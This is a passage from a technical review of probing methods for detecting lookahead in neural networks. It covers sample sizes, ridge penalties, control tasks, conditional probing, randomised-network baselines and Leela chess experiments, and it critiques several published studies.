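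Suppose a probe has to decide between two equally common classes, such as whether the network's next-but-one move will be a capture. Each activation list has d numbers. It equals its class's average plus random noise, and the noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same spread, here 1, in every direction. Let Δ be the distance between the two class averages. The classifier works as follows:

1. Average the training activations in each class.
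2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, w.
3. Project each new activation list onto w and assign it to the class whose average is nearer.

With unlimited training data, w points exactly from one class average to the other. The halfway point is Δ/2 from each average, so the accuracy is Φ(Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For Δ = 1 this is 69%.

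With n training examples, half from each class, each average has an error of variance 2/n in every direction, so their difference has an error of variance 4/n in every direction. Only one direction carries the signal, but the errors accumulate over all d of them. The squared length of w is therefore about Δ² + 4d/n instead of Δ², while its component along the true direction is still about Δ. Projecting onto this tilted direction gives

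accuracy ≈ Φ(Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n))).

The table shows the result for d = 5,120, a common width for large language models.

| Training examples | Accuracy if Δ = 1 | Accuracy if Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 53% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 69% | 60% |

A linear probe trained on 1,000 examples would reach about 54% accuracy on activations from which the best linear probe could reach 69%. With 500 independent test items, the experiment would usually give a null result, because 54% is about 4 points above chance and the minimum detectable effect is 5.6 points. With 10,000 test items, it would detect the signal but put the probe's accuracy at no more than about 55%. That bound would be correct for this probe, but it is 14 points below the accuracy of the best linear probe.

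*High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* describes the same problem in classifying tumours by gene activity, where accumulated noise in the estimated class averages can make a classifier that uses every feature as poor as random guessing. It proposes selecting the important features first. In the example above, if an experimenter could find 100 dimensions that contained the whole signal, 1,000 examples would be enough for about 66%. The selection has to use only training data, and it adds the risk of discarding the dimensions that carry the signal.

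Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a good probe needs more data to learn which directions to discount. The formula is best used for planning, and it is probably optimistic for signals in noisy directions.

Pimentel and colleagues found a clear case of this kind of failure. They compared activations from BERT, a language model whose activations for a word depend on its context, with vectors from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's activations identify the word, so in theory they contain at least as much information about its part of speech as fastText's vector does. But in six of the eleven languages tested, the estimate for BERT was lower. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while the probe on fastText left 0.23.

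Pimentel and colleagues attribute these impossible results to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, since Marathi had the smallest training set, under 3,000 words, and its estimate favoured BERT. Still, the researchers had taken far more care than usual, training 50 networks of varying depth and width for each estimate and keeping the one that did best on validation data.

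### Regularisation, learning curves and optimisation checks

A linear probe with 5,120 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 5,000 examples perfectly, including a random one. Regularisation discourages this. The most common kind, ridge, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so the probe uses large weights only where they reduce the loss substantially.

In this setting, a well-tuned ridge probe would not do much better than the simple classifier that scored 54% in the table. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier finding that, for two equally common Gaussian clouds, the best ridge penalty is infinite, whatever the ratio of examples to dimensions. As the penalty grows, the weights shrink towards zero, but their direction approaches the difference between the class averages, so the best ridge probe is the mean-difference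 classifier itself. When one class is more common than the other, the best penalty is finite. An experimenter doesn't know in advance which case applies, and should try penalties across several orders of magnitude and choose between them on validation data.

A learning curve shows whether more training data would help. The experimenter trains the same probe on, say, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training set, retuning the penalty each time, and plots the test scores. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower limit on what that family of probes can achieve. For example, the accuracy of Sion's probe nearly doubled when the training set grew about fourfold.

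A flat curve is harder to interpret. In the example with Δ = 1, going from 250 training examples to 1,000 raises the accuracy only from 52% to 54%, a difference too small to detect with a test set of a few hundred items. The curve would look flat at chance level even though the attainable accuracy is 69%. A curve that levels off well above chance is good evidence that the probe has enough data, but one that stays at 50% may still rise with much more data.

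If the curve has left chance level, the formula allows a rough extrapolation. Let z be the value for which Φ(z) equals the accuracy. Rearranging gives

1/z² = 4/Δ² + 16d/(nΔ⁴),

so a plot of 1/z² against 1/n should be a straight line, and its value at 1/n = 0 gives the accuracy with unlimited data. Scores of 58.8% with 5,000 examples and 61.3% with 10,000 would point to the correct limit of 69%. The extrapolation needs large test sets, because an error of half a point in either score moves the limit a good deal, and it is only as good as the assumption of isotropic noise.

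Comparing a probe's training and test scores helps to explain why it performs badly. A probe that does well on its training examples and badly on new ones needs more data or a stronger penalty. If it does badly on both, the probe family may be too weak, the penalty may be too strong, or the optimiser may have failed. Repeating the training from several random starting points and with several learning rates will expose many optimiser failures. Comparing probe families will too, because a larger probe that can imitate a smaller one should reach a training loss at least as low. If it doesn't, its training went wrong.

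### An attempt to calculate how much data is enough

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to calculate a sufficient amount of training data instead of finding it by trial and error. The method compares two probing set-ups, such as the same probe on two different networks. The experimenter measures the difference between their scores in a small pilot study, then uses a theorem from learning theory to find a training set size large enough to keep each score within half that difference of its ideal value.

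The theorem applies to a finite family of F classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of the trained classifier differs from that of the best in the family by at most

√(2 ln(2F/δ) / n).

To use the theorem, Zhu and colleagues need to know the size of the family. A logistic regression on D inputs has D + 1 weights, and each weight, stored in 32 bits, can take 2³² values. They put the size of the family at 2³² × (D + 1). With D = 4,096 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the theorem requires about 40,000 training examples to guarantee a gap of at most 5 points.

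The count is wrong because each weight can take any of its values independently of the others, so the numbers of values should be multiplied, not added. A lock with four ten-digit wheels, for example, has 10,000 settings, not 40. The family has (2³²)^(D+1) members. The logarithm of that number is about 90,900, whereas the mistaken count gives about 30, and the required training set grows from 40,000 examples to about 73 million. For 65,536 examples, Zhu and colleagues report a guaranteed gap of at most 3.9 points. The corrected formula guarantees only that the gap is below 167 points, which rules nothing out because two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points.

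A linear probe can need far fewer than 73 million examples, because the theorem covers the worst possible data and a family's size in bits is a poor guide to how easily it overfits. For the isotropic example with 4,096 inputs, the mean-difference formula shows that about 22,000 training examples keep the probe within 5 points of the best linear score whatever the value of Δ, and about 145,000 keep it within 2 points. So 40,000 examples would be enough for a 5-point gap in that idealised case, but the theorem doesn't show this, and a 5-point gap is too wide to support a claim that the signal is smaller than 2 points.

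The paper's experiments don't depend on the count, and they suggest that even the mistaken bound is too high. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a copy fine-tuned on scrambled text for 200 steps. About 1,000 training examples and 256 test examples were enough to tell the two apart reliably, while the recommendation based on the bound was between 17,000 and 50,000 training examples, depending on the pilot. With the corrected count, the recommendations would be in the millions.

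The method also has a problem with null results. Because it sets the training size by the difference seen in the pilot, the recommended size grows without limit as that difference approaches zero. Zhu and colleagues call such comparisons collapsed and the resulting recommendations meaningless. In their example, they trained a logistic regression and a probe with 20 hidden units to detect whether someone had swapped two words in a sentence. With about 65,000 training and 16,000 test examples, they could not distinguish the two probes' scores, so a hidden layer doesn't always matter. A learning curve is more useful than either version of the bound for someone who wants to claim that a network does not look ahead.

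### Does a failed non-linear probe rule out a linear signal?

Researchers often train one non-linear probe and treat its score as covering linear probes too. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do this in their study of how far ahead language models plan. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and on a path-finding task, in which the model reads a list of connections between numbered points and writes a route from the start to the goal.

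Their main method uses two separate networks instead of probes. One compresses the activations from the whole prompt into one of 256 codes, and the other compresses the model's later internal state, just before it produces some future token, into one of 64. The researchers count how often each pair of codes occurs together and use the counts to estimate the mutual information between them. On the grammar task, the estimate fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. On the shorter path-finding task, the prompt's code carried more information about the second intermediate point on the route than about the first, which suggests a longer horizon.

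For comparison, they also trained two-layer probes to predict future tokens from the activations. These clearly beat guessing only for the next token, and the researchers call the results inconclusive. They ran the probes on the grammar task, where the mutual information also fell quickly. The evidence for a longer horizon comes from path-finding, for which the paper reports no probes. The two methods therefore never disagreed on the same data about whether the model looks far ahead, so the results don't show that mutual information revealed planning that probes had missed.

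Estimating mutual information by counting pairs of codes gives too high a value in small samples, because even unrelated codes coincide unevenly by chance. With 256 and 64 codes, the excess is about 11,600/N bits for N pairs, or 0.12 bits for 100,000 pairs. The paper's appendix gives this bias the opposite sign. The bias matters most when the signal is faint, so some of the mutual information that remains at long horizons could be an artefact.

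Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that a linear probe is a special case of their two-layer probe, so the two-layer results are an upper bound on what a linear probe could extract. This holds for the best possible probe of each kind, because, as Xu and colleagues prove, enlarging a family of probes can never raise its lowest achievable loss. But experiments measure trained probes, and when training data is limited, a trained two-layer probe can perform worse than a trained linear one.

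That is a real possibility here because the probes received the activations from every layer and every position in the prompt. For a model with 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per position and prompts of up to 24 tokens, the input is about 590,000 numbers. By the mean-difference formula with Δ = 1, a linear probe on an input of this size would reach only 54% accuracy with 100,000 training examples. If the whole signal were at a single layer and position, a linear probe that read only those 1,024 numbers would reach nearly 69% with the same examples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues plot the probes' accuracy against training steps, which shows whether the optimiser has settled but not whether more examples would help.

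*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also reports results for probes trained to predict an agent's distance from the goal in a grid world. From activations taken after the model's reasoning, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.47, higher than the non-linear probe's 0.36. The non-linear probe had the smaller average error, 2.67 steps against 3.13, so neither was better on both measures. But the linear probe's higher R² shows that the non-linear probe's R² was not a true upper bound on what a probe could achieve.

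The same researchers trained larger probes, built as small transformers, to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. They varied the number of layers to check whether the probe was solving the maze itself. They reasoned that if it were, larger probes should consistently do better, but the four-layer probe did not consistently beat the smaller ones. A shortage of data would produce the same pattern, so the comparison can't distinguish a probe that isn't solving the maze from one that hasn't had enough data to learn how. The probes had only 3,000 training trajectories, and a fully trained four-layer probe should in principle be able to match a two-layer one by leaving its extra layers unused.

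Experimenters can fix this with little extra work by training a linear probe alongside every non-linear one, choosing between them on validation data, and basing the negative claim on the better one. They can also build the non-linear probe as a linear probe plus a correction, train the linear part first, and penalise the correction so that it stays at zero unless it helps. If that probe still scores clearly below the plain linear one on new data, it was trained badly, and its failure is not evidence about the network.

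## Control tasks, selectivity and baselines

A strong probe is less likely to miss a signal, but it is also better able to learn its task by itself. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this ability because they were concerned about false positives, in which researchers credit a network with what the probe learned by itself. Control tasks are less useful for interpreting a failed probe, where the choice of baseline matters more.

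### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe has to label each word in a sentence as a singular noun, a past-tense verb or one of 43 other categories. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe to predict the correct tags from the activations, and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
2. Give every word in the vocabulary one random tag, drawn so that each tag is about as common as in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition, and it then stays a preposition in every sentence.
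3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the selectivity.

The network can't have learned the random tags in advance, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word from the activations and matching it to a memorized tag.

Hewitt and Liang applied the procedure to the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. They also tried a harder task, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For this task, the linear probe in the table is bilinear because it has to compare pairs of words.

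| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependency | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised tagging accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered selectivity by more than 21 points, so the small gain in accuracy may come from the probe's capacity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points.

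### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, avoided a separate classifier by placing 200 vectors in front of the input to the language model GPT-2 and training only those vectors, so that GPT-2 itself would produce the right tag. This method scored 94.28% on real tags and 74.48% on a control task, a selectivity of 19.80. Prompting looked less selective than a probe with a hidden layer, which had a selectivity of 24.43, and a linear probe, which had 40.81.

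Another test suggested the opposite, that prompting learns the least by itself. Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights to random values and repeated the real tagging task. Prompting scored 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always giving the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.84% and the probe with a hidden layer scored 47.89%.

To resolve the contradiction, they also ran the control task on the random network. Control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting, and from 69.58% to 45.71% for the probe with a hidden layer. It therefore depends partly on how easily the method can tell words apart in the activations, and training a network changes that. Selectivity describes a probe together with a particular set of activations, so it can't be used to rank probing methods in general. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper,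 defines it the same way.

### Selectivity and failed probes

Control tasks do little to prevent false negatives, and choosing a probe for its selectivity can cause them. On the dependency task, the bilinear probe was the most selective but scored 4.9 points below the probe with two hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. If the baseline had been 90%, the bilinear probe would have given a null result even though both larger probes would have beaten the baseline.

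Researchers usually make a probe more selective by giving it fewer hidden units, penalising its weights more strongly or training it on less data. Less data helps on tagging because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of random tags, but it substantially lowered accuracy on the real dependency task. Each of these changes can make a probe miss a weak signal. If a highly selective probe finds no signal, that is therefore weaker evidence that the signal is absent than the same result from a well-trained probe that could have memorised more.

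Low selectivity alone is not a null result. On the dependency task, the probe with one hidden layer had a selectivity of −0.7 but still found the right word 92.3% of the time.

A control task can help check whether a probe failed because its training was broken. A probe that predicts random tags with 92.8% accuracy has memorised arbitrary pairings of words and tags, so its optimiser works and its labels line up with the right activations. If the same set-up then fails to predict a future move, broken training is unlikely to be the reason. But the identity of the current word is usually a strong signal, and a probe that can detect it may still have too little data to detect a weak one.

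### Control tasks for future moves and words

A control for a future-state variable should target any shortcut that might predict the future. In chess, one shortcut is the move the network is about to play. Following Hewitt and Liang, an experimenter could assign a random follow-up to each possible next move and train the probe to predict it. The resulting accuracy measures how well the probe can use the next move to look up a memorized follow-up, but not how well the next move predicts the actual follow-up.

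Swapping follow-ups between games shows how much of a probe's accuracy the next move could explain. The experimenter pairs the activations from each game with the follow-up from another. If the other game is chosen at random, the probe can learn only how common each follow-up is. If the other game must have the same next move, the probe can also learn which follow-ups tend to go with that move. Suppose a probe scores 45% on the real follow-ups, 5% after a random swap and 38% after a matched one. The next move could then account for 33 of the 40 points between the random swap and the real follow-ups.

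Swaps should stay within the training set or within the test set. If the probe predicts several steps, each swap should move the whole future at once. Each matched group needs many games, because a game with a unique next move has no other game to swap with.

Position within an episode is another shortcut, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) shows how to control for it. Two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning on 25 kinds of problem. The researchers took the activations at one token of the reasoning and inserted them into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't, and used a linear probe to predict the label.

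This label records the outcome of an intervention, which is different from a future state, but probes for future states face the same difficulty. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting how far the reasoning has got. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls:

- The origin control gives every position one fixed random label, so the probe can succeed only by recognising positions.
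- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer depend on anything else in the activations.

On LLaMA, the real probe had an average AUROC of 0.836, the origin control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. The origin control scores higher than the within-position control because its labels depend entirely on position, which makes position more useful than it is for the real labels. The within-position control is the better estimate of how much the probe gained from differences in success rate between positions. By that estimate, these differences explain only about 0.05 of the probe's 0.34 advantage over chance, which is 0.5.

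The same study shows that a near-null probe result can be misleading. On Causal Judgement, a set of yes-or-no questions, the probe for Qwen had an AUROC of only 0.52. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the recovering activations and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. Turning the activations of the immediate-answer run in the resulting direction raised accuracy from 56% to 86%, so the two groups did differ in a way that affected the answer.

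One possible explanation is that recovering activations push towards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others, depending on which is correct. A single linear probe used for every question can't combine the direction of the push with the correct answer, just as it can't work out an Othello disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The 86% doesn't show that Qwen could have found the answers unaided, because the researchers used the correct answers to sort the activations.

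### Raw inputs and untrained networks

Even if a probe beats every shuffled control, it may be using only information that was already in the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this with training a classifier on a camera's pictures, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera has learned to recognise objects. Researchers can measure the input's contribution by training the same probe on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network.

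A linear probe may do poorly on raw text or a raw board because of the format. An untrained network with the same architecture is a fairer baseline, because its activations are the same size and mix information from different words or squares. But studies differ in which weights they leave untrained. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and a linear probe then reached 39% on tagging. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that combine them, and a linear probe reached 96.3%. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the choice of which weights to reset can make a baseline much easier or harder to beat.

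Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo's second layer for parts of speech, using an untrained version as a baseline. A linear probe scored 96.6% on the trained layer, only 0.3 points more than on the untrained one. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.0% on the trained layer and 97.1% on the untrained one. Someone who looked only at these scores might conclude that the second layer contains nothing about parts of speech beyond what the word vectors supply.

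The control task suggests otherwise, because the linear probe could predict random tags with about 76% accuracy from the untrained network but only 65% from ELMo's second layer. Words are harder to identify in the second layer, so the probe there probably relies more on grammatical information that ELMo has computed. A trained network can therefore replace some easily decoded information about its input with information it has computed, and a probe can still score the same on it as on an untrained network.

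### How a strong baseline can hide lookahead

The same thing can happen with future moves. Suppose a probe has to predict which of two equally common follow-ups a chess network will play. In 80% of positions the board makes the answer obvious, and in the other 20% only lookahead reveals it. A probe on the board gets all the easy positions and half the hard ones right, for a score of 90%. Suppose also that one layer of the network represents the follow-up only in the hard positions. A probe on that layer gets all the hard positions and half the easy ones right, for a score of 60%. Subtracting the board probe's score as a baseline gives −30 points, even though the layer represents the follow-up in all the positions where only lookahead reveals it.

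Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a solution. They train one probe on the baseline input b together with the activations h, and another on b together with a list of zeros. The activations' contribution is

score(b, h) − score(b, 0).

In the chess example, the first probe can reach 100% and the second 90%, so the activations add 10 points. If the score is the negative of the average loss, the difference estimates the usable information that h adds to b:

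I_V(h → y | b) = H_V(y | b) − H_V(y | b, h).

Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on ELMo, with its word vectors as the baseline. By simple subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the word vectors, and the second layer had 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's shortfall from the first was in information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a larger model, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but conditional probing showed that the part absent from the word vectors lasts much deeper. For sentiment and the names of people and places, the two methods showed the same trends.

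Razlighi and colleagues used subtraction in their chess-puzzle experiment, so the gain of 5.7 points may understate what the activations add beyond the board and the first move.

Conditional probing needs enough training data, because the combined probe may have thousands more inputs than the baseline probe and can score lower just because it overfits. One remedy is to train the baseline part first, then add the activations with a separate penalty on their weights.

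Comparing a probe with a baseline can't show that a network doesn't look ahead if the baseline leaves too little to explain. If a probe trained on the board alone scores 98%, adding the activations can raise the score by at most 2 points, however far ahead the network looks. A baseline that contained a chess engine might predict every follow-up, and the activations would then add nothing even if the network ran a full search. For a null result to be informative, the test needs positions on which the baseline does poorly, such as pairs of similar boards that lead to different follow-ups. Experimenters should choose these positions without looking at the baseline's test errors, because if they kept only the items it got wrong, its score would be zero by construction.

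### The dispute over animals in stories

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict features of a language model's whole response from its activations at the end of the prompt. In one task, the model wrote a story with an animal character, and the probe had to pick the animal from four options before the model had written a word. The probes had one hidden layer, and the researchers used validation data to choose its size and which of the model's layers to probe. The probes scored well above random guessing, including on stories from a different dataset. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan their responses.

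Dong and colleagues require that the next word not give away the feature being probed, and they wrote their prompts to meet this requirement. Otherwise, if a model will answer in either French or English, a probe could predict "oui" or "yes" by detecting the language of the first word. The requirement doesn't deal with clues in the prompt itself. An opening sentence about a pond makes a duck or a frog more likely, and a probe could detect the pond in the activations whether or not the model had already settled on an animal. Random guessing is too weak a baseline to rule this out.

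Dong and colleagues also note that the predictions improve through the layers, and take this as evidence of learned computation. But the probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, and in the earliest layers that token has received little information from the other words. We would therefore expect poor early scores even if the probe used only clues from the opening sentence.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that successful prediction isn't enough to show planning. They define a model as planning only if it represents a later word or idea, and that representation both causes the model to produce the word or idea and shapes the words leading up to it. In an appendix, they repeat the animal experiment, in which the model received the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence introducing a new animal. For Llama-3 8B,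 one of the models that Dong and colleagues had used, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first.

Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They replaced the activations at the last token of the first prompt, in all layers, with those from the second. If the model had already chosen its animal at that token, the swap should have made it write about the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

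This is good evidence that the activations at that token don't usually determine the animal. It is weaker evidence that the model has no plan, because the rest of the first prompt stayed in place and the model could still use it. A plan stored at several tokens could survive a change to one of them. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might matter and that the intervention worked better on Llama-3 8B than on the other models. They also argue that the sentences contain few hints of the coming animal. "Small" and "curious" suit a fox, but also many other animals.

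The two experiments are compatible, because the activations can predict the animal without controlling it. Neither result shows how much of the prediction comes from the words of the prompt, and Hanna and Ameisen report no baseline that uses only the input. A probe on the opening sentence alone would provide one, and a conditional probe would show what the activations add. The test set would have to be larger, though. Hanna and Ameisen typically had a little over 600 stories and used a fifth of them for testing. With 120 test items, the minimum detectable effect is about 11 points for a score near 50%, so a modest contribution from the activations would probably go unnoticed.

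If the activations provided no information about the animal beyond what the prompt provides, Dong and colleagues' result would no longer be evidence of planning. It would not be evidence against planning either, since the model might select the animal later or represent its choice in other activations.

### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal version of the untrained-network baseline. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number.

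For a probe, the proposed test works as follows. Researchers randomise the network's weights R times, train the same probe on each random network, and count how many of these probes score at least as high as the probe on the trained network. If the count is k, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(R + 1).

With 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, so 20 are just enough for a test at the 5% level. With 100, the trained network has to beat at least 96 of them.

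The paper applies the test to BERT, using 100 random networks for comparison. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the trained network, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

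The test is useful for a null result because it can show that the input and the architecture would have produced an apparent success anyway. But a non-significant result can also come from too little data. The sentiment probes were trained on only 900 reviews at a time, and BERT has 768 activations per token. By the mean-difference formula, a linear probe with that many inputs and training examples would reach about 59% accuracy where unlimited data would allow 69%. The trained network's advantage over the random ones also grew in the later layers, which suggests a real difference that the experiment was too small to confirm.

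Random layers can also make information harder to read. In another experiment, a linear probe predicted the locations of places from a language model's word vectors with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the vectors had passed through random layers. A trained layer with an R² of 0.41 would beat the random layers but do worse than the word vectors, so researchers also need the raw-input baseline.

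For a negative claim about lookahead, the size of the difference between the trained and random networks matters more than its p-value. Researchers can score both on the same episodes, resample the episodes, and report an upper bound on the trained network's advantage. If that bound is 1 point and the probe had enough training data, training the network did little to make the future easier for this probe to decode. If the bound is 10 points, the trained network may still represent much about the future that the random networks do not.

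## Which layers, positions, horizons and inputs were searched

An upper bound on a probe's advantage applies only to the activations the probe read, the horizons it predicted and the kind of input the network received. The chess network Leela is a useful example of how easily a narrow search could miss lookahead, because researchers know a good deal about where Leela represents its later moves.

### Where Leela represents a later move

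Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. Each layer has 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is Leela's next move after the opponent's reply.

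The researchers located the important activations by activation patching:

1. Take a puzzle that Leela solves and change one detail of the board, such as the position of one piece, so that Leela no longer favours the winning move.
2. Run Leela on the changed board and record its activations.
3. Run Leela on the original board, but at one layer replace the activations of one square with those from the changed board.
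4. Measure how far the log odds of the winning move fall. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)).

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55. The altered square mattered most in the early layers and the first move's landing square in the late ones. The third move's landing square, which varies from puzzle to puzzle, stood out only in the layers between them.

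The probe has a form suited to this arrangement. In layer 12, one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The probe compares pairs of squares in the same way:

Pr(t₃ = y) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c).

Here t₁ and t₃ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, h_y is the list of activations for square y, U and V are learned matrices with 32 rows and 768 columns, and c is a learned constant. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A separate probe of the same form predicts the square the piece starts from.

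Jenner and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on 70% of their 22,500 puzzles. The probe after layer 12 correctly predicted the third move's landing square in 92% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. The random copy is a rather weak baseline, since a probe might predict many of these moves from a good description of the board alone. The evidence that Leela uses the information comes from the patching results.

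### What a narrower search would have reported

Researchers often average activations over positions before probing them. For Leela, where the positions are the 64 squares of the board, this could have erased the signal. If Leela marked the third move's landing square by adding the same list of numbers, v, to that square's activations, the average would contain v/64 whichever square it was, so a probe could not use the mark to locate the square.

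If each square had a different mark, the average would keep some of the signal. Averaging 64 squares divides the signal by 64 and independent noise by 8, so the signal becomes eight times weaker relative to the noise. A probe that could tell two classes apart with 93% accuracy from the right square would be only 57% accurate from the average.

Probing the same square in every puzzle would be little better. If third moves landed equally often on every square, a probe on e4 would read the right activations in one puzzle out of 64.

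The choice of layer matters too. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the Leela experiments to later moves and found that probe accuracy drops sharply at the last layer, probably because the network has to output only the next move. Someone who probed only that layer would have underestimated how far ahead Leela looks.

Patching can suggest where to probe, but it shouldn't be the only guide. Cruz found that patching the landing squares of the opponent's moves had no significant direct effect when Leela's own moves landed elsewhere. Probes could still identify those squares with high accuracy, generally highest at layer 13, so an experimenter who probed only for moves with large patching effects would have missed this result.

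In text, the equivalent choice is which token to probe. For example, researchers have looked for a couplet's upcoming rhyme at the newline before its second line. On a parity task, a probe's accuracy jumps within a single reasoning step.

### Choosing horizons

Cruz probed as far as the seventh move, using 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions. Accuracy generally fell with distance, but the fourth move, which is the opponent's, was harder to read than the fifth, which is Leela's. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, but still above that of a probe on a random network. Because the decline was uneven, an experimenter who tested later and later moves and stopped at the first null result could miss moves further ahead that a probe can read.

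The result also depends on the kind of puzzle. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the third move's landing square and Leela's fifth move went elsewhere. It had hardly any effect when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth. Pooling these puzzles would have produced an average that described neither kind.

Lookahead can also cover moves that the network never makes. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela's output was split between two first moves. Patching the third move's landing square in one line of play often made Leela favour the first move of the other line. A probe trained only on the moves actually played could miss such alternatives.

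Behaviour can show which horizons are worth probing. Razlighi and colleagues trained video-generating models on maps with two mirror-image corridors, one of them blocked by a wall at some distance from the start. A model had to take account of the wall to choose the correct first step reliably. A model trained to show only its first move and the resulting map chose correctly 99.4% of the time when the wall was one cell away, 92.8% at two cells and 57.8% at three, and it was at chance from five cells onwards. For this model, it would be unsurprising if a probe failed to find the wall at eight cells. That null result wouldn't carry over to a model trained for longer, since eight times the training was enough to solve every test map.

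### Inputs are part of the search

Jenner and colleagues didn't expect Leela to look ahead in every position, so they looked for positions where simple rules of thumb would fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles and applied three filters:

- A much smaller chess network had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela itself had to give each of those moves at least 50%.
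- The small network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly predictable.

The 22,500 puzzles that remained are 2.5% of the original set. That isn't an estimate of how often Leela looks ahead, since it may also do so in easier puzzles. But if the signal did occur only in those 2.5%, an experiment on unfiltered puzzles would have had great difficulty finding it. An advantage of 20 points on 2.5% of the inputs, and none on the rest, averages out at 0.5 points. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting it takes

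N = (2.49 × 0.5/0.005)² ≈ 62,000

independent test items.

| Share of inputs with a 20-point advantage | Average advantage | Test items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 points | about 40 |
| 25% | 5 points | 620 |
| 10% | 2 points | 3,900 |
| 2.5% | 0.5 points | 62,000 |

An experimenter who could recognise the relevant puzzles would have to screen only about 1,600 to find the 40 needed for the test.

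The training set needs filtering as well as the test set, because dilution in the training set lowers a probe's score even more. Suppose a signal would let the best linear probe reach 69% on the relevant puzzles. By the mean-difference formula, a probe on one square's 768 activations would reach 68% after training on the 22,500 relevant puzzles. If it were trained on all 900,000 puzzles, including those 22,500, it would reach only 58% on the same relevant puzzles, because the others add noise and no signal.

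Filtering can also skew the inputs. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, usually because Leela has sacrificed a piece there. The evidence for lookahead was generally weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ, so a result from the selected set is less informative about those puzzles.

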